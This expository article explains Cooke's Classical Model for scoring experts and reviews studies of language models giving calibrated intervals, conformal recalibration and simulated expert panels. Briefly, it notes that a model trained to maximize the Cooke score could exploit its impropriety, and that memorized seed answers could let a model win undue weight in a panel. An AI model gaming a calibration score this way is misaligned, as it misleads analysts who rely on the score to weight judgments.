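In 1988 Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed testing experts before relying on them. Each expert answers the target questions, which the analyst wants answered, and seed questions from the same field. The experts don't know the answers to the seed questions, but the analyst does or soon will. The method is called the Classical Model because it scores experts by analogy with classical hypothesis testing (Cooke and Goossens, 2008, *TU Delft expert judgment data base*).

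For each question, the expert gives a 5% quantile, a median and a 95% quantile. An expert who gives 22, 25 and 27 for the heating value of coke thinks there is a 5% chance that the true value is below 22, an even chance that it is below 25 and a 5% chance that it is above 27. These numbers divide the scale into four bins, and the true value, 24.8, falls in the second. If the expert's probabilities are right, then over many questions 5% of the true values should fall in the first bin, 45% in the second, 45% in the third and 5% in the fourth.

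The analyst counts the true values in each bin and compares the counts with the expected ones:

statistic = 2 × Σ n_k ln(n_k / e_k)

Here n_k is the number of true values in bin k and e_k is the number expected there. An empty bin adds nothing. The statistic is zero for a perfect match and grows with the mismatch. If the expert is calibrated and there are many unrelated seeds, the statistic follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The Cooke score is the p-value, the probability that a calibrated expert would get a statistic at least this large. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

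Suppose an expert answers 20 seed questions and the true values fall 4, 6, 6 and 4.

| Bin | Expected | Observed | Contribution to the statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% quantile | 1 | 4 | 11.09 |
| 5% quantile to median | 9 | 6 | −4.87 |
| Median to 95% quantile | 9 | 6 | −4.87 |
| Above the 95% quantile | 1 | 4 | 11.09 |
| Total | 20 | 20 | 12.4 |

The Cooke score is about 0.006, so a calibrated expert would almost never do this badly. The medians are fine, with ten true values above them and ten below, but the ranges are too narrow. Eight true values lie outside them when there should be two.

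If the expert had answered only ten questions, with 2, 3, 3 and 2 true values in the four intervals, the proportions would be the same, but the statistic would halve to 6.2 and the Cooke score would rise to 0.10. That is above the usual 5% threshold, so the test would not detect the same overconfidence.

Part of the difference comes from the approximation. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) shows that with ten seeds the statistic's distribution is quite far from chi-square. Calculating the score from the exact probabilities of all possible counts gives about 0.06 for this expert instead of 0.10, which is still above 0.05. A simpler test, which counts only the misses, does detect the problem. Colson and Cooke calculate a p-value of 0.01 when four of ten true values fall outside an expert's 90% ranges. The Cooke score also responds to medians that are too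 high or too low, so it needs more evidence of any single fault. Counting misses is therefore the better test for an analyst who only wants to know whether ranges are too narrow.

Small differences in the Cooke score mean little. With ten seeds, the counts can't match the expected shares exactly, so the highest possible score is 0.83, for counts of 1, 4, 4 and 1. Hanea and Nane describe a second expert who gives the same ranges but whose median is exactly right on four questions. This expert is more accurate but scores only 0.39, because the rule assigns a true value that equals the median to the bin below it, which makes the counts 1, 6, 2 and 1. Hanea and Nane advise treating scores above about 0.05 as good and not ranking experts by differences within that range.

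### From scores to weights

An expert could be well calibrated by giving very wide ranges, which would be of little use. The Classical Model therefore also calculates an information score, which is higher when an expert's probability is concentrated in a small part of the scale. The analyst takes the span of all the experts' quantiles and the true value, if known, and extends it by 10% at each end. The information score for one question is then

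Σ f_k ln(f_k / r_k)

where f_k is the probability the expert puts in bin k (0.05 or 0.45) and r_k is the share of the scale that the bin covers. On a scale from 0 to 100, quantiles of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, and quantiles of 40, 50 and 60 score about 1.15. Concentration isn't quite the same as narrowness. Hanea and Nane give the example of 15, 17 and 75, which also scores 1.15 because 45% of the probability lies between 15 and 17.

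The expert's weight is proportional to the Cooke score times the information score, and experts whose Cooke score is below a cut-off get no weight. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the weighted combination the best score on the seeds when it is scored as if it were another expert. Information scores within a panel usually differ by a factor of about three, but Cooke scores differ by several orders of magnitude, so an expert can't make up for bad calibration with narrow ranges.

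The combination averages the experts' probability distributions, not their quantiles. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, give the example of one expert whose 90% range is 0 to 1 and another whose range is 10 to 11. Averaging the endpoints gives 5 to 6, which is as narrow as each expert's range but contains no value that either thought likely. In 18 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke reviewed, combinations made by averaging quantiles had a Cooke score below 0.05.

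One of those studies, by Rothlisberger and colleagues, estimated how much species carried by ships had cost the Great Lakes region. Nine experts answered 13 seed questions, such as the weight of fish landed in 2006, which official reports published only after the interviews. They also answered 41 target questions, including what the catch would have been if ocean ships had never reached the lakes. All nine had strong credentials, but their Cooke scores ranged from 0.45 down to about two in a billion. Only two experts received any weight. The one who scored 0.45 received 65%, and one who scored 0.10 but gave more concentrated answers received 35%. The weighted combination had a Cooke score of 0.93, against 0.04 for an equal average of all nine. The two combinations gave similar medians, but the equal average's 90% ranges were a third wider.

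### Choosing seed questions

The method assumes that an expert who does well on the seed questions will do well on the target questions, so the seeds have to resemble the targets. Colson and Cooke give the population of Venice as an example of a bad seed, because experts are no better than other people at general-knowledge questions and their results on them don't predict how they do in their own field.

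Hanea and Nane rank seeds by two properties: whether they come from the same subject as the targets, and whether their answers lie in the future. The best seeds are predictions in the same subject, such as vaccination figures due in an official report next month. Past values from a neighboring subject are the last resort. No data existed for a parasite that had newly appeared in one oyster species, so the analysts asked about the same parasite in another species and a related parasite in the same species.

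Seeds should also have the same format as the targets. Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which experts who were better at giving quantiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other. The seeds should make experts reason about several uncertainties at once, as the targets do, rather than recall facts. The specialists who help write the seeds can't serve on the panel.

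Cooke originally recommended eight to ten seeds. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15, though they say this number comes from experience and not from proper studies. If analysts can't find any suitable seeds, Cooke and Goossens advise them to drop the claim that the result has passed an empirical test and aim for something more modest, such as a survey of expert opinion.

### The record of human experts

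The 33 studies date from 2006 to March 2015, cover subjects from volcanoes to health insurance, and use 7 to 17 seeds each. Of the 320 experts, 87 (27%) had a Cooke score above 0.05, and more than half scored below 0.005. About a fifth of the panels had no expert above 0.05, and about two thirds had at least two. By 2019, Cooke and colleagues had data from 49 studies, in which 133 of 516 experts (26%) scored above 0.05.

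Experts often misjudge the limits of their own knowledge, and their reputation is a poor guide to which of them judge those limits better. Colson and Cooke cite a review of six panels in which experts' ratings of each other matched years of experience and publication records but not performance.

To test whether weighting by performance helps, analysts need questions that were not used to set the weights. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, calculated the weights from 80% of each study's seeds and tested the combination on the rest. Ten seeds can be split into eight for the weights and two for the test in 45 ways, and Colson and Cooke averaged the results over all the splits. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this strong would occur about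 one time in a thousand. In the later set of studies, performance weights won in 42 of 49.

The performance-weighted combination had the better combined score because its answers were about twice as informative as the equal average's. On new questions in the 49 studies, it was somewhat less well calibrated, with a mean Cooke score of 0.43 against 0.54. Somebody who cares only about ranges that contain the true value as often as they should has little reason to prefer it. But the weights do seem to help with best guesses. In an earlier cross-validation by Eggstaff and colleagues, the median of the performance-weighted combination was closer to the truth than that of the equal average in 74% of 75 million test predictions. Those predictions come from repeated splits of the same few dozen studies, so they are far from independent.

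### Objections and replies

*Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) reports that critics have objected that the Cooke score isn't proper, so honest answers may not get the best expected score, and that different seed questions could have given the experts quite different weights. In an extreme, invented case of the first problem, an expert has to estimate 20 percentages and knows only that they all lie between 3 and 97.

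| Quantiles given | Number of questions | Bin of the true value |
|---|---|---|
| 97, 98, 99 | 1 | Below the 5% quantile |
| 1, 98, 99 | 9 | 5% quantile to median |
| 1, 2, 99 | 9 | Median to 95% quantile |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | Above the 95% quantile |

The counts are 1, 9, 9 and 1, so the Cooke score is a perfect 1, although the expert believes none of these answers. For answers on a scale from 0 to 100, the information score averages 1.7, higher than the score for quantiles of 40, 50 and 60.

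Cooke and Goossens reply that the weights are proper in a weaker sense. With a cut-off and many seeds, experts maximize their expected weight by reporting their honest average probabilities over the whole set. The invented expert meets this condition because the averages are right, even though the individual answers are absurd. An analyst would notice such answers at once in an interview. The weakness would matter more if a developer trained a language model to maximize the score.

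Cooke also argues that scoring each question separately, as the Brier score does, has its own flaw, because a forecaster who gives every coin toss a 50% chance of heads gets the same total whether 50 or 100 of 100 tosses come up heads. Splitting the Brier score into its components distinguishes the two cases. The average score per toss is 0.25 in both, but with 50 heads it is all uncertainty that no constant forecast could avoid, while with 100 heads it is all miscalibration.

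Strong evidence supports the second objection. Colson and Cooke found that removing a single seed can change an expert's Cooke score by a factor of three or more. Cooke and colleagues also reanalyzed a 2018 study of melting ice sheets, which had 20 experts and 16 seeds, by recalculating the weights for all 560 possible sets of 13 seeds. Eight experts received some weight in at least one version, and seven of the eight ranged from none of the weight to all of it. Cooke and colleagues conclude that cross-validation supports the method of weighting but not any particular set of weights.

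Despite this instability, some experts really are better at judging their own uncertainty, even if ten seeds often can't identify them. Cooke and colleagues tested whether the differences between experts were only luck by shuffling the answers within each panel, so that every artificial expert had a random mixture of the real experts' answers, and repeating this 1,000 times per study. If the differences were luck, the real panel's average Cooke score should exceed 95% of the shuffled averages in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20.

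Researchers have also disagreed about how to run the cross-validation. Robert Clemen, who first raised the question, left out one seed at a time and found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng later found no significant difference in 40 studies. Colson and Cooke reply that leaving out one seed is biased against performance weights. In their example, one expert puts the chance of heads at 80% and another at 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both deserve the same weight, and the combination gives tails 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the first expert gets four times the second's weight, and the combination gives the missing tail only 32%. Whichever result is removed, the weights shift toward the expert who thought it less likely. The example shows the direction of the bias but not its size, because it uses a simpler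 weighting rule than the Classical Model's. Cooke invented the model and co-wrote most of the favorable evidence here, so an independent repetition would be valuable.

The hardest objection to answer is that testing experts on seeds does not validate their judgments about the targets. Researchers later learned the true values of the targets in only two of the 45 studies conducted before 2006, and in none of the 33 that followed. Cross-validation shows that results on some seeds predict results on other seeds, which the same analysts chose in the same way. Cooke and Goossens respond by asking whoever commissioned the study whether an expert who was confidently wrong on every seed should have as much influence as one who did well. Most people would say no. This is a good argument for using seeds to detect bad judges of uncertainty, but a weaker one for trusting a 90% range on a target that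 differs from all of the seeds.

### Seeds that share a cause

The Cooke score and the standard error of 9 points for 20 answers both assume that the seeds are unrelated. Suppose a tester takes the higher heating values of 20 fuels from one table. A model that confuses these with the lower heating values, which leave out the heat recovered by condensing steam, will be too low on nearly all of them because of that one mistake.

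Calleo found that related seeds can give even a perfectly calibrated expert a very low Cooke score. If one shock, such as a worldwide rise in political violence, moves many true values in the same direction, they fall into the same bins for every expert. In simulations with strongly related seeds, the usual calculation rejected 39% of calibrated experts at the 5% level when there were 30 seeds and 68% when there were 100. The rate rose because extra seeds added apparent evidence much faster than real evidence.

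The main correction divides the number of seeds by a design effect, which measures how much the seeds repeat each other. The result is the effective number of seeds. Calleo estimated this number for three published studies by recording each seed's region, period and type of quantity, and assuming that seeds with more of these in common are more strongly related.

| Study | Seeds | Effective seeds | Range under other assumptions |
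|---|---|---|---|
| Political violence | 21 | 11 | 8 to 15 |
| Terrorism and conflict | 18 | 13 | 10 to 15 |
| Oil and economic growth | 20 | 11 | 8 to 14 |

In the worked example, the counts 4, 6, 6 and 4 gave a Cooke score of 0.006. If those 20 seeds carried only as much information as 11, the statistic would fall from 12.4 to 6.8 and the score would rise to about 0.08, so the evidence of overconfidence would no longer meet the 5% standard.

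Even after the correction, none of the three panels scored well as a whole. In the study of political violence, all 15 experts scored below 0.001 before the correction, and only one came close to 0.05 afterwards. Results for individual experts often depended on the assumptions. One expert on terrorism rose from 0.015 to 0.079 under the main assumptions, but only to 0.017 when Calleo related the seeds by type of quantity alone. More data of the same kind can't settle this. When all the true values are higher than an expert's medians, the cause may be bias or one surprising event, and a single set of outcomes can't show which.

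Related seeds also limit what a test can show. If every pair of seeds has a correlation of at least 0.25 on Calleo's scale, even a very large set gives no more information than about 15 unrelated ones. A tester therefore learns more from a few questions on different subjects than from many on the same one. Calleo recommends recording each seed's region, period and type of quantity. This takes no extra effort while the analyst is writing the questions, and it lets the analyst estimate the overlap later.

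The same reasoning applies to answers scored as right or wrong. If questions come in groups of m, and answers within a group have a correlation of ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). If the 20 questions come from four datasheets, five from each, and ρ is 0.3, the standard error rises from 9 percentage points to 13.

### Delphi, SHELF and IDEA

The Classical Model keeps the experts' answers separate and combines them by formula. Other procedures let the experts influence each other and differ mainly in when this happens and who produces the final number.

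In the Delphi method, experts give estimates and reasons over several rounds. After each round, they see each other's answers, usually without names, and may revise their own. The aim is to move toward agreement. If the experts still disagree at the end, the analyst can average their answers.

SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, brings the experts together with a facilitator. The experts first write their quantiles in private, then discuss their differences, and finally agree on one distribution that a rational, impartial observer might hold after hearing the discussion. The group's judgment replaces the formula, so SHELF needs no seed questions, but it produces no score to show whether the group was overconfident.

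IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Each expert makes a private estimate, discusses the results with the group, and then makes a second private estimate. The analyst combines the second estimates by formula. The discussion can clear up misread questions and bring out evidence that only one person knew, but nobody has to agree with the group. Analysts can also add seed questions and weight each expert's second estimate by their performance on those questions.

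Discussion can also do harm. Colson and Cooke warn that discussion-based procedures may not overcome bad group dynamics, and Hanea and Nane mention dominant personalities among the risks of putting all the experts in one room.

### When the expert is a language model

An analyst can put the same seed questions to a language model, but the model may have memorized the answers. For a human panel, a figure from an obscure dataset or a report the panelists haven't read is a reasonable seed. A model may have seen that figure in training, in which case the seed tests its recall rather than the judgment it needs for the target questions.

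Memorized seeds can distort the Cooke score in either direction. Suppose a model has memorized 20 true values exactly and gives each one as its median. The rule for ties puts every true value in the second bin, so the Cooke score is less than one in a million. If rounding instead makes half of the medians slightly too high and half slightly too low, the bin counts become 0, 10, 10 and 0, and the score is 0.24. The model then passes easily, and its tiny ranges give it a very high information score. In a panel with human experts, it could receive most of the weight on target questions that nobody has answered.

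The safest seeds for a model are therefore measurements that nobody has published, or values that became public only after its training ended, if it can't search the web. These resemble the predictions that Hanea and Nane consider best for people. For older values, the analyst can first ask the model for the figure directly and drop any seed that it reproduces to the last digit. This check misses any value the model remembers only roughly.

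Repeated runs of one model can't replace a panel of experts, because they share everything the model has learned and differ only through the random choice of words. Experts on a panel have different training and experience, so some of their errors cancel. Averaging runs of one model removes the random variation but leaves any error they have in common. Choosing the run with the best Cooke score would mostly reward luck, because that run would be no more skilled than the others on the target questions. Different models make a better panel, but they may have learned the same mistake from the same source.

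Running the model more times doesn't add seed questions either. Ten runs on 20 seed questions produce 200 sets of quantiles, but only 20 true values to compare them with. If the runs mostly agree, the standard error of the model's accuracy stays close to 9 percentage points, rather than falling to the 3 points that 200 independent answers would give.

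## Language models as experts in elicitation studies

Experts on a Classical Model panel answer with quantiles because a single number doesn't show how sure they are. Researchers now ask language models for quantiles too. *Had enough of experts?* (2024), an early attempt, used one model at a time. Later studies scored models' answers against known values, corrected the answers and assembled panels of simulated experts.

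### Asking for an interval and scoring it

In the simplest format, the analyst asks the model for a best estimate and for lower and upper bounds at a stated confidence level. For example, a model might put the heating value of coke at 25, with a 95% interval from 22 to 28. The analyst can also ask for quantiles, or for a whole probability distribution, from which they can compute an interval at any level.

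Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true value. If a model's 95% intervals have 60% coverage, the model is overconfident. Coverage, like the Cooke score, ignores how wide the intervals are. The interval score, which Winkler introduced in 1972, therefore adds the width of the interval to a penalty for missing. For an interval from l to u at level 1 − α,

score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from the true value to the nearer bound, if it lies outside)

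Lower scores are better. At the 95% level, α is 0.05 and the multiplier is 40. If the true value is 25, the interval 10 to 20 misses it by 5 and scores 10 + 40 × 5 = 210, while the interval 0 to 40 contains it and scores its width, 40. If the true value is 15, both intervals contain it, so they score their widths, 10 and 40.

The score is proper, meaning that honest bounds give the best expected score. Raising the upper bound by one unit adds 1 point for width and removes 40 points of penalty if the truth lies above the new bound. Raising it therefore improves the expected score as long as the model assigns more than a 2.5% (1 in 40) probability to the truth being higher. The best upper bound is the 97.5% quantile of the model's own distribution, and the best lower bound is the 2.5% quantile.

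Scoring in original units would give a question about millions of people far more weight than one about a percentage. Analysts can avoid this by first taking logarithms of the bounds and the true value. The interval from 10 to 20 then has the same width as the one from 10 million to 20 million.

### How often the intervals contain the truth

*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) introduced FermiEval, a test built from Science Olympiad questions that ask for order-of-magnitude estimates, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. Answers are given as powers of ten, so "12 to 14" means between 10¹² and 10¹⁴. On 500 test questions, the 99% intervals of small commercial models contained the listed answer only about 65% of the time. Asking for a higher confidence level barely changed coverage. GPT-4o-mini's coverage was 63% for 90% intervals, 59% for 95% intervals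 and 64% for 99% intervals.

GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities were more informative about its uncertainty than the intervals it stated. When the researchers built intervals from the whole numbers with the highest probability, coverage rose to 85%, 89% and 90% at the three levels. Some of the overconfidence therefore seems to arise when the model puts its uncertainty into words. Epstein and colleagues suggest that the model acts as if it had access to only part of its own probability distribution. If that part held 65% of the probability, coverage would be 59%, 62% and 64%, which is roughly what they measured, but a model that ignored the requested level would also produce roughly those results.

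Errors in the answer key may account for some of the misses. The key lists 10¹³ as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania, but the state's area is about 119,000 square kilometers and a penny is 19 millimeters across, so the number is more than 10¹⁴. The test would therefore mark a model wrong for correctly giving the exponent as "14 to 15".

*OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) avoided questions with published answers by using 178 statistics newly calculated from data on salaries, company funding and health. Most describe a group defined by randomly chosen conditions. One example is the average weight of adults with diabetes whose blood mercury falls within a certain range. Six models each gave a probability distribution for the true value. Their distributions were compared with estimates made from a few randomly drawn records.

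A model's answer was about as accurate as an estimate from five records. OpenAI's o4-mini came closer to the truth than a five-record estimate for 74% of the health statistics, 51% of the funding statistics and 37% of the salary statistics. In all three fields, combining the model's distribution with five records gave a better estimate than the five records alone about 70% of the time.

The models were overconfident about company funding but underconfident about salaries. On funding, even the best models' intervals had to extend three standard deviations on either side of the estimate to cover 80% of the true values, compared with 1.3 for a calibrated normal distribution.

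In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) found much worse overconfidence. They asked eleven models 400 questions, 100 from each of four datasets: a personality survey, the US health survey NHANES, health statistics by country, and job listings. A typical question was what percentage of people in Germany are extremely high in conscientiousness. The models' 95% intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. Larger models did better. The figure was 42.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

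The models did worst on NHANES. Their median prediction for its percentages was 18.0%, while the true median was 40.3%. They beat a constant guess of 50% on only 61% of these questions, compared with 89% of the personality questions. That comparison exaggerates the difference between the fields, because a guess of 50% is easier to beat for rare traits than for common conditions. The low predictions are stronger evidence of a real weakness. OpenEstimate may have found better results on the same survey because many of its questions are about averages of familiar measurements, such as weight and cholesterol.

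More reasoning did not consistently help. Hobor and colleagues found no significant change in coverage between low, medium and high effort across the nine models that reason before answering. Some apparent effects of effort came from missing answers. At low effort, DeepSeek-Reasoner used up its token budget and gave no usable answer to 89% of the questions. Its median error on the rest, which were probably the easier questions, was 6%, compared with 24% at high effort, when it answered every question.

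Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, found some benefit from reasoning on a different task. They asked eleven models for 90% intervals on 1,000 numerical questions about events after the models' training, such as the size of the 2025 silver deficit. With a search tool, coverage ranged from 61.5% to 79.1%. In a separate comparison without search, high reasoning effort raised Claude Opus 4.5's coverage from 65% to 73%, but GPT-5.1 did slightly worse at high effort than at low. Most models covered over 80% of true values between 1 and 10, but under 65% of those above 100,000.

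### Whether the prompt's wording explains the narrow intervals

In survey statistics, a 95% confidence interval describes how much a result would vary from one sample of people to another. If 40% of 500 people answer yes to a question, the usual interval runs from about 36% to 44%. A model asked for such a percentage might guess 40% and attach the interval that a survey report would print, even if it had little basis for the 40%. The prompts that Hobor and colleagues used could be read as asking for this kind of interval, because they ask about survey results and use the phrase "95% confidence interval".

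| Study | What the models estimated | Term in the prompt | Level | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobor and colleagues | Survey and population statistics | Confidence interval | 95% | 9% to 44% |
| Epstein and colleagues | Orders of magnitude | Confidence interval | 99% | About 65% |
| Qin and Andriushchenko | Future figures | Prediction interval | 90% | 61.5% to 79.1% |

Sampling error can't explain the other two results, because no survey has measured how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania, and a forecast of next year's silver deficit has no sample to report. Renda and colleagues told models to express uncertainty about the true population value, not variation between individuals, and still found overconfidence about company funding. Models therefore give intervals that are too narrow even when the prompt leaves little room to interpret the question as being about a survey.

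The objection may still explain why coverage was so much lower in the study by Hobor and colleagues. The three studies differ in their models, questions, levels and wording, so comparing them can't show whether it does. A direct test would put the same 400 questions to the same models in both wordings. Wording has some effect. When Qin and Andriushchenko added the 90% level to a prompt that had asked for an interval without stating a level, GPT-5.4's coverage rose from 68% to 75%. An analyst can avoid the ambiguity by asking for two values, one that the truth has a 2.5% chance of falling below and one that it has a 2.5% chance of exceeding.

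### Conformal recalibration

If a model's intervals are too narrow, an analyst can use questions with known answers to work out how much to widen them. Conformal recalibration does this and guarantees coverage under one condition. For example, an analyst might want 80% intervals and have nine questions with known answers.

1. Ask the model for an estimate and an 80% interval on each question.
2. Divide the distance between the estimate and the truth by the width of the interval. If the estimate is 50, the interval is 45 to 55 and the truth is 62, the ratio is 12/10 = 1.2.
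3. Sort the nine ratios. Here they are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9, 1.2, 1.5 and 2.5.
4. Multiply 0.8 by the number of questions plus one, rounding up if necessary. This gives 0.8 × 10 = 8, so take the eighth ratio, 1.5.
5. For a new question, extend the interval 1.5 widths to each side of the estimate. If the model answers 40, with an interval from 36 to 44, the new interval is 40 ± 12, or 28 to 52.

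If each estimate lies in the middle of its interval, the original intervals contained the true value in only four of nine cases, those where the ratio was 0.5 or less. The new intervals are three times as wide.

The guarantee follows from how the ratios rank. If the new question comes from the same pool as the other nine, its ratio is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth among the ten. It therefore has an 80% chance of being no larger than the eighth smallest of the original nine, however bad the model's intervals are.

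Hobor and colleagues used this method with 30 questions from each dataset and brought coverage close to 95% for most combinations of model, effort and dataset. The ratio was typically between 2 and 5. Their formula extends the interval by that many widths on each side, so the new intervals are four to ten times as wide, although they describe them as two to five times as wide. Epstein and colleagues used a version that adds a fixed amount to both ends, which works when all the answers are on one scale. It raised coverage to about the stated level and cut GPT-4o-mini's interval score at the 99% level from 238 to 109.

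The method needs more questions with known answers at higher confidence levels. For 95% intervals, the position in step 4 is 0.95 × (n + 1), which exceeds n unless there are at least 19 questions. The minimum of 15 that Hobor and colleagues recommend is therefore too low for a 95% guarantee. With 20 questions, the position is 20, so the model's worst miss determines the width of every future interval. The guarantee also holds only on average across possible sets of questions, and about 12% of sets of 20 would produce intervals with less than 90% coverage.

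The guarantee no longer applies if the new questions differ in kind from the ones used to adjust the intervals. Suppose that on undocumented questions the model's errors are twice as large relative to its stated intervals. The nine ratios would then run from 0.2 to 5.0, and only five would fall within the limit of 1.5. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* that such a shift usually pushes coverage below the target. Their method gives more weight to known questions whose text resembles the new ones, and it improved coverage across MMLU's exam subjects. But similar wording doesn't guarantee similar errors. For example, two questions about neighboring parts of a machine may read alike even though only one has a published answer.

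Changing how the model runs can break the guarantee even if the questions stay the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, tested this with eight small models on multiple-choice questions, where the method returns a set of options instead of an interval. They varied the temperature, which controls how evenly the model spreads its probabilities, and the numerical precision of the model's parameters. With a 90% target, average coverage on MMLU-Pro was 90.2% when the settings matched those used for the adjustment. When the settings differed, it fell to 63.9%, and the worst case was 50.8%. These figures are for a low temperature, where the failures were concentrated. In other cases a mismatch did little harm or made the sets larger than necessary.

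### Panels of simulated experts

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) replaced the human experts of a Delphi study with five personas played by the same model. One persona might be a malware analyst and another a compliance officer. Another copy of the model summarized their answers between rounds. They aimed to estimate quantities that nobody can observe directly, such as the chance that an attacker with certain tools succeeds.

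To check the panel's accuracy, Lorenz and Fritz used published results from three benchmarks of how often AI agents succeed at cybersecurity tasks. They hid one success rate at a time and gave the panel the remaining rates and descriptions of the agents and tasks. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the panel's average estimate correlated with the hidden rates at .91 to .98. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12.3 to 20.0 for guessing the mean of the other rates. The personas answered only once in this test, so it can't show whether their discussion improves accuracy.

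Part of the correlation came from easy distinctions. On BountyBench, one of the three benchmarks, agents repaired 25% to 90% of the software flaws but detected at most 12.5%, so a panel could do well just by telling repair tasks from detection tasks. Within a single type of task, the correlation was .71.

The personas' ranges were much less reliable than their estimates, and contained the true rate in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz caution against treating the ranges as calibrated intervals.

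The researchers then removed evidence to see what the estimates depended on. With the names of the agents and the benchmark hidden, and only the numbers left, the correlation within task types fell to between −.40 and .30. Most of the lost accuracy returned when they restored the agents' names, so the panel was using what the model had learned about those agents. (Even a negative correlation is unsurprising here. When the hidden rate is high, the mean of the others is lower, so a panel that guesses near the mean will tend to move in the wrong direction.)

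The models did not estimate accurately from remembered knowledge alone. When Lorenz and Fritz asked for the agents' success rates on Cybench without supplying any other results, the average error was 18.9 points for GPT-5.1 and 13.4 for Opus 4.1, compared with 4.5 and 4.9 for the panels. This check tested whether the models had memorized the answers, and the large errors suggest that the models had not. But GPT-5.1's error was almost as large as the 20.0 points from guessing the mean. The high correlations therefore reflect inference from comparable results in the prompt more than remembered expertise. A thinly documented field may have no comparable results to supply.

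The panels often agreed with human experts. In one study, people estimated how likely an attacker was to develop working malware with help from AI systems of increasing ability. GPT-5.1's panel differed from one group of experts by 5.0 percentage points on average, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. Agreement was weaker for open-ended counts and distant forecasts. In a ransomware study, the human experts' median estimate of the number of attackers in the most advanced scenario was 30, while GPT-5.1's panel gave 27 and Opus 4.1's gave 175.

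That study also shows how discussion can spread a mistake. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay a ransom, and those who pay give $550,000 on average. The question was about the average payment, but four of the five personas in each panel multiplied the two figures and started from about $165,000. After reading the summary, the one Opus persona that had started from the right figure cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000. Rewording the question to make it clearer fixed the problem.

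The personas provided little variety, as did repeated runs of one model. In the ransomware study, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 points on average before discussion, and the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After discussion, these differences fell to 0.5 and 4.4 points. The gap between models is therefore a better sign of uncertainty than the spread within a panel.

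### Necessary conditions when the target can't be observed

An analyst can't check an estimate of an unobservable quantity against the true value, but can still test the estimator. Lorenz and Fritz propose two conditions that any reliable estimator must meet. It must be accurate and calibrated on similar questions whose answers are known, and its estimates must respond sensibly when relevant evidence is added or removed. Failing either condition is a reason to reject the estimator. They treat agreement with experts and sound written reasons only as supporting evidence, since experts can be wrong.

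Lorenz and Fritz conclude that their panels meet both conditions. This is fair for the average estimates, whose calibration error was between 1.6 and 4.1 percentage points for the two main models, but the personas' ranges have less support. Someone could use a panel's average estimate with some confidence on questions like those in the benchmarks, but would still lack a tested measure of how far off it might be.

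Some requirements for a model's estimates can be checked without knowing the correct answers. A model's 99% interval for a quantity should be at least as wide as its 90% interval, and its estimate of a distance should represent the same length whether the question asks for miles or kilometers. An analyst can check both requirements on the target questions themselves, although a model could meet them by being consistently wrong.

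Meeting all of these conditions doesn't prove that an estimate of the target is accurate. A panel could predict benchmark scores well, respond to every piece of evidence in the right direction and still overestimate the damage from real attacks by a factor of ten, because nobody has measured how scores translate into damage. Human experts might agree with the panel's estimate because they rely on the same published reports. After a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that simulated experts can give coherent and plausible estimates of cybersecurity risk, but researchers have yet to show that the absolute numbers are right. They also noted that it is circular for language models to estimate the risks of systems like themselves, since any blind spot in the model could affect both the system and the estimate of its risk.

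## When experts disagree or the answer key is wrong

A model's answer can conflict with the answer key even when the model has made no mistake. If the key is wrong, it needs correcting. If the question has more than one reasonable reading, it needs new wording or a key that accepts the right answer under each reading. If informed experts read the question the same way and still disagree, the tester has to record how their opinions divide, because no single answer would represent them.

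It can be hard to tell a wrong answer key from an ambiguous question. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) described the solution to each question in *Humanity's Last Exam* as unambiguous and easy to verify. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions for *HLE-Verified* and found many faults. One was a plain mistake in the key, which gave the reticular formation as the damaged part of the brain in a patient with a complete palsy of the oculomotor nerve, which moves most of the eye muscles. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to the midbrain, where the nerve's nucleus lies.

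Another question concerned speculative decoding, which speeds up text generation by having a draft model propose tokens that a target model accepts or rejects. The task was to give the expected acceptance rate in a check that uses one model for both jobs. The answer in the key was less than 1, because graphics processors run the two steps with different routines that round numbers slightly differently. Zhai and colleagues changed this to exactly 1, which follows from the algorithm. But an engineer who ran the check might well measure slightly less than 1, so the fault may be that the question didn't specify theory or practice.

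### What a faulty key does to the measurement

Suppose a model gives every answer 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time, but a fifth of the answers in the key are wrong. If the answers are free text, there are so many possible errors that a wrong answer will almost never match a wrong key. The model then gets credit only when it and the key are both right, so its measured accuracy is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. The model therefore looks 16 percentage points overconfident even though it is perfectly calibrated.

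With two options, a wrong answer always matches a wrong key. Measured accuracy is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, and the model looks 12 points overconfident. The size of the distortion depends on how reliable the model is:

| Confidence and true accuracy | Measured accuracy, free text | Measured accuracy, two options |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 50% |
| 80% | 64% | 68% |
| 95% | 76% | 77% |

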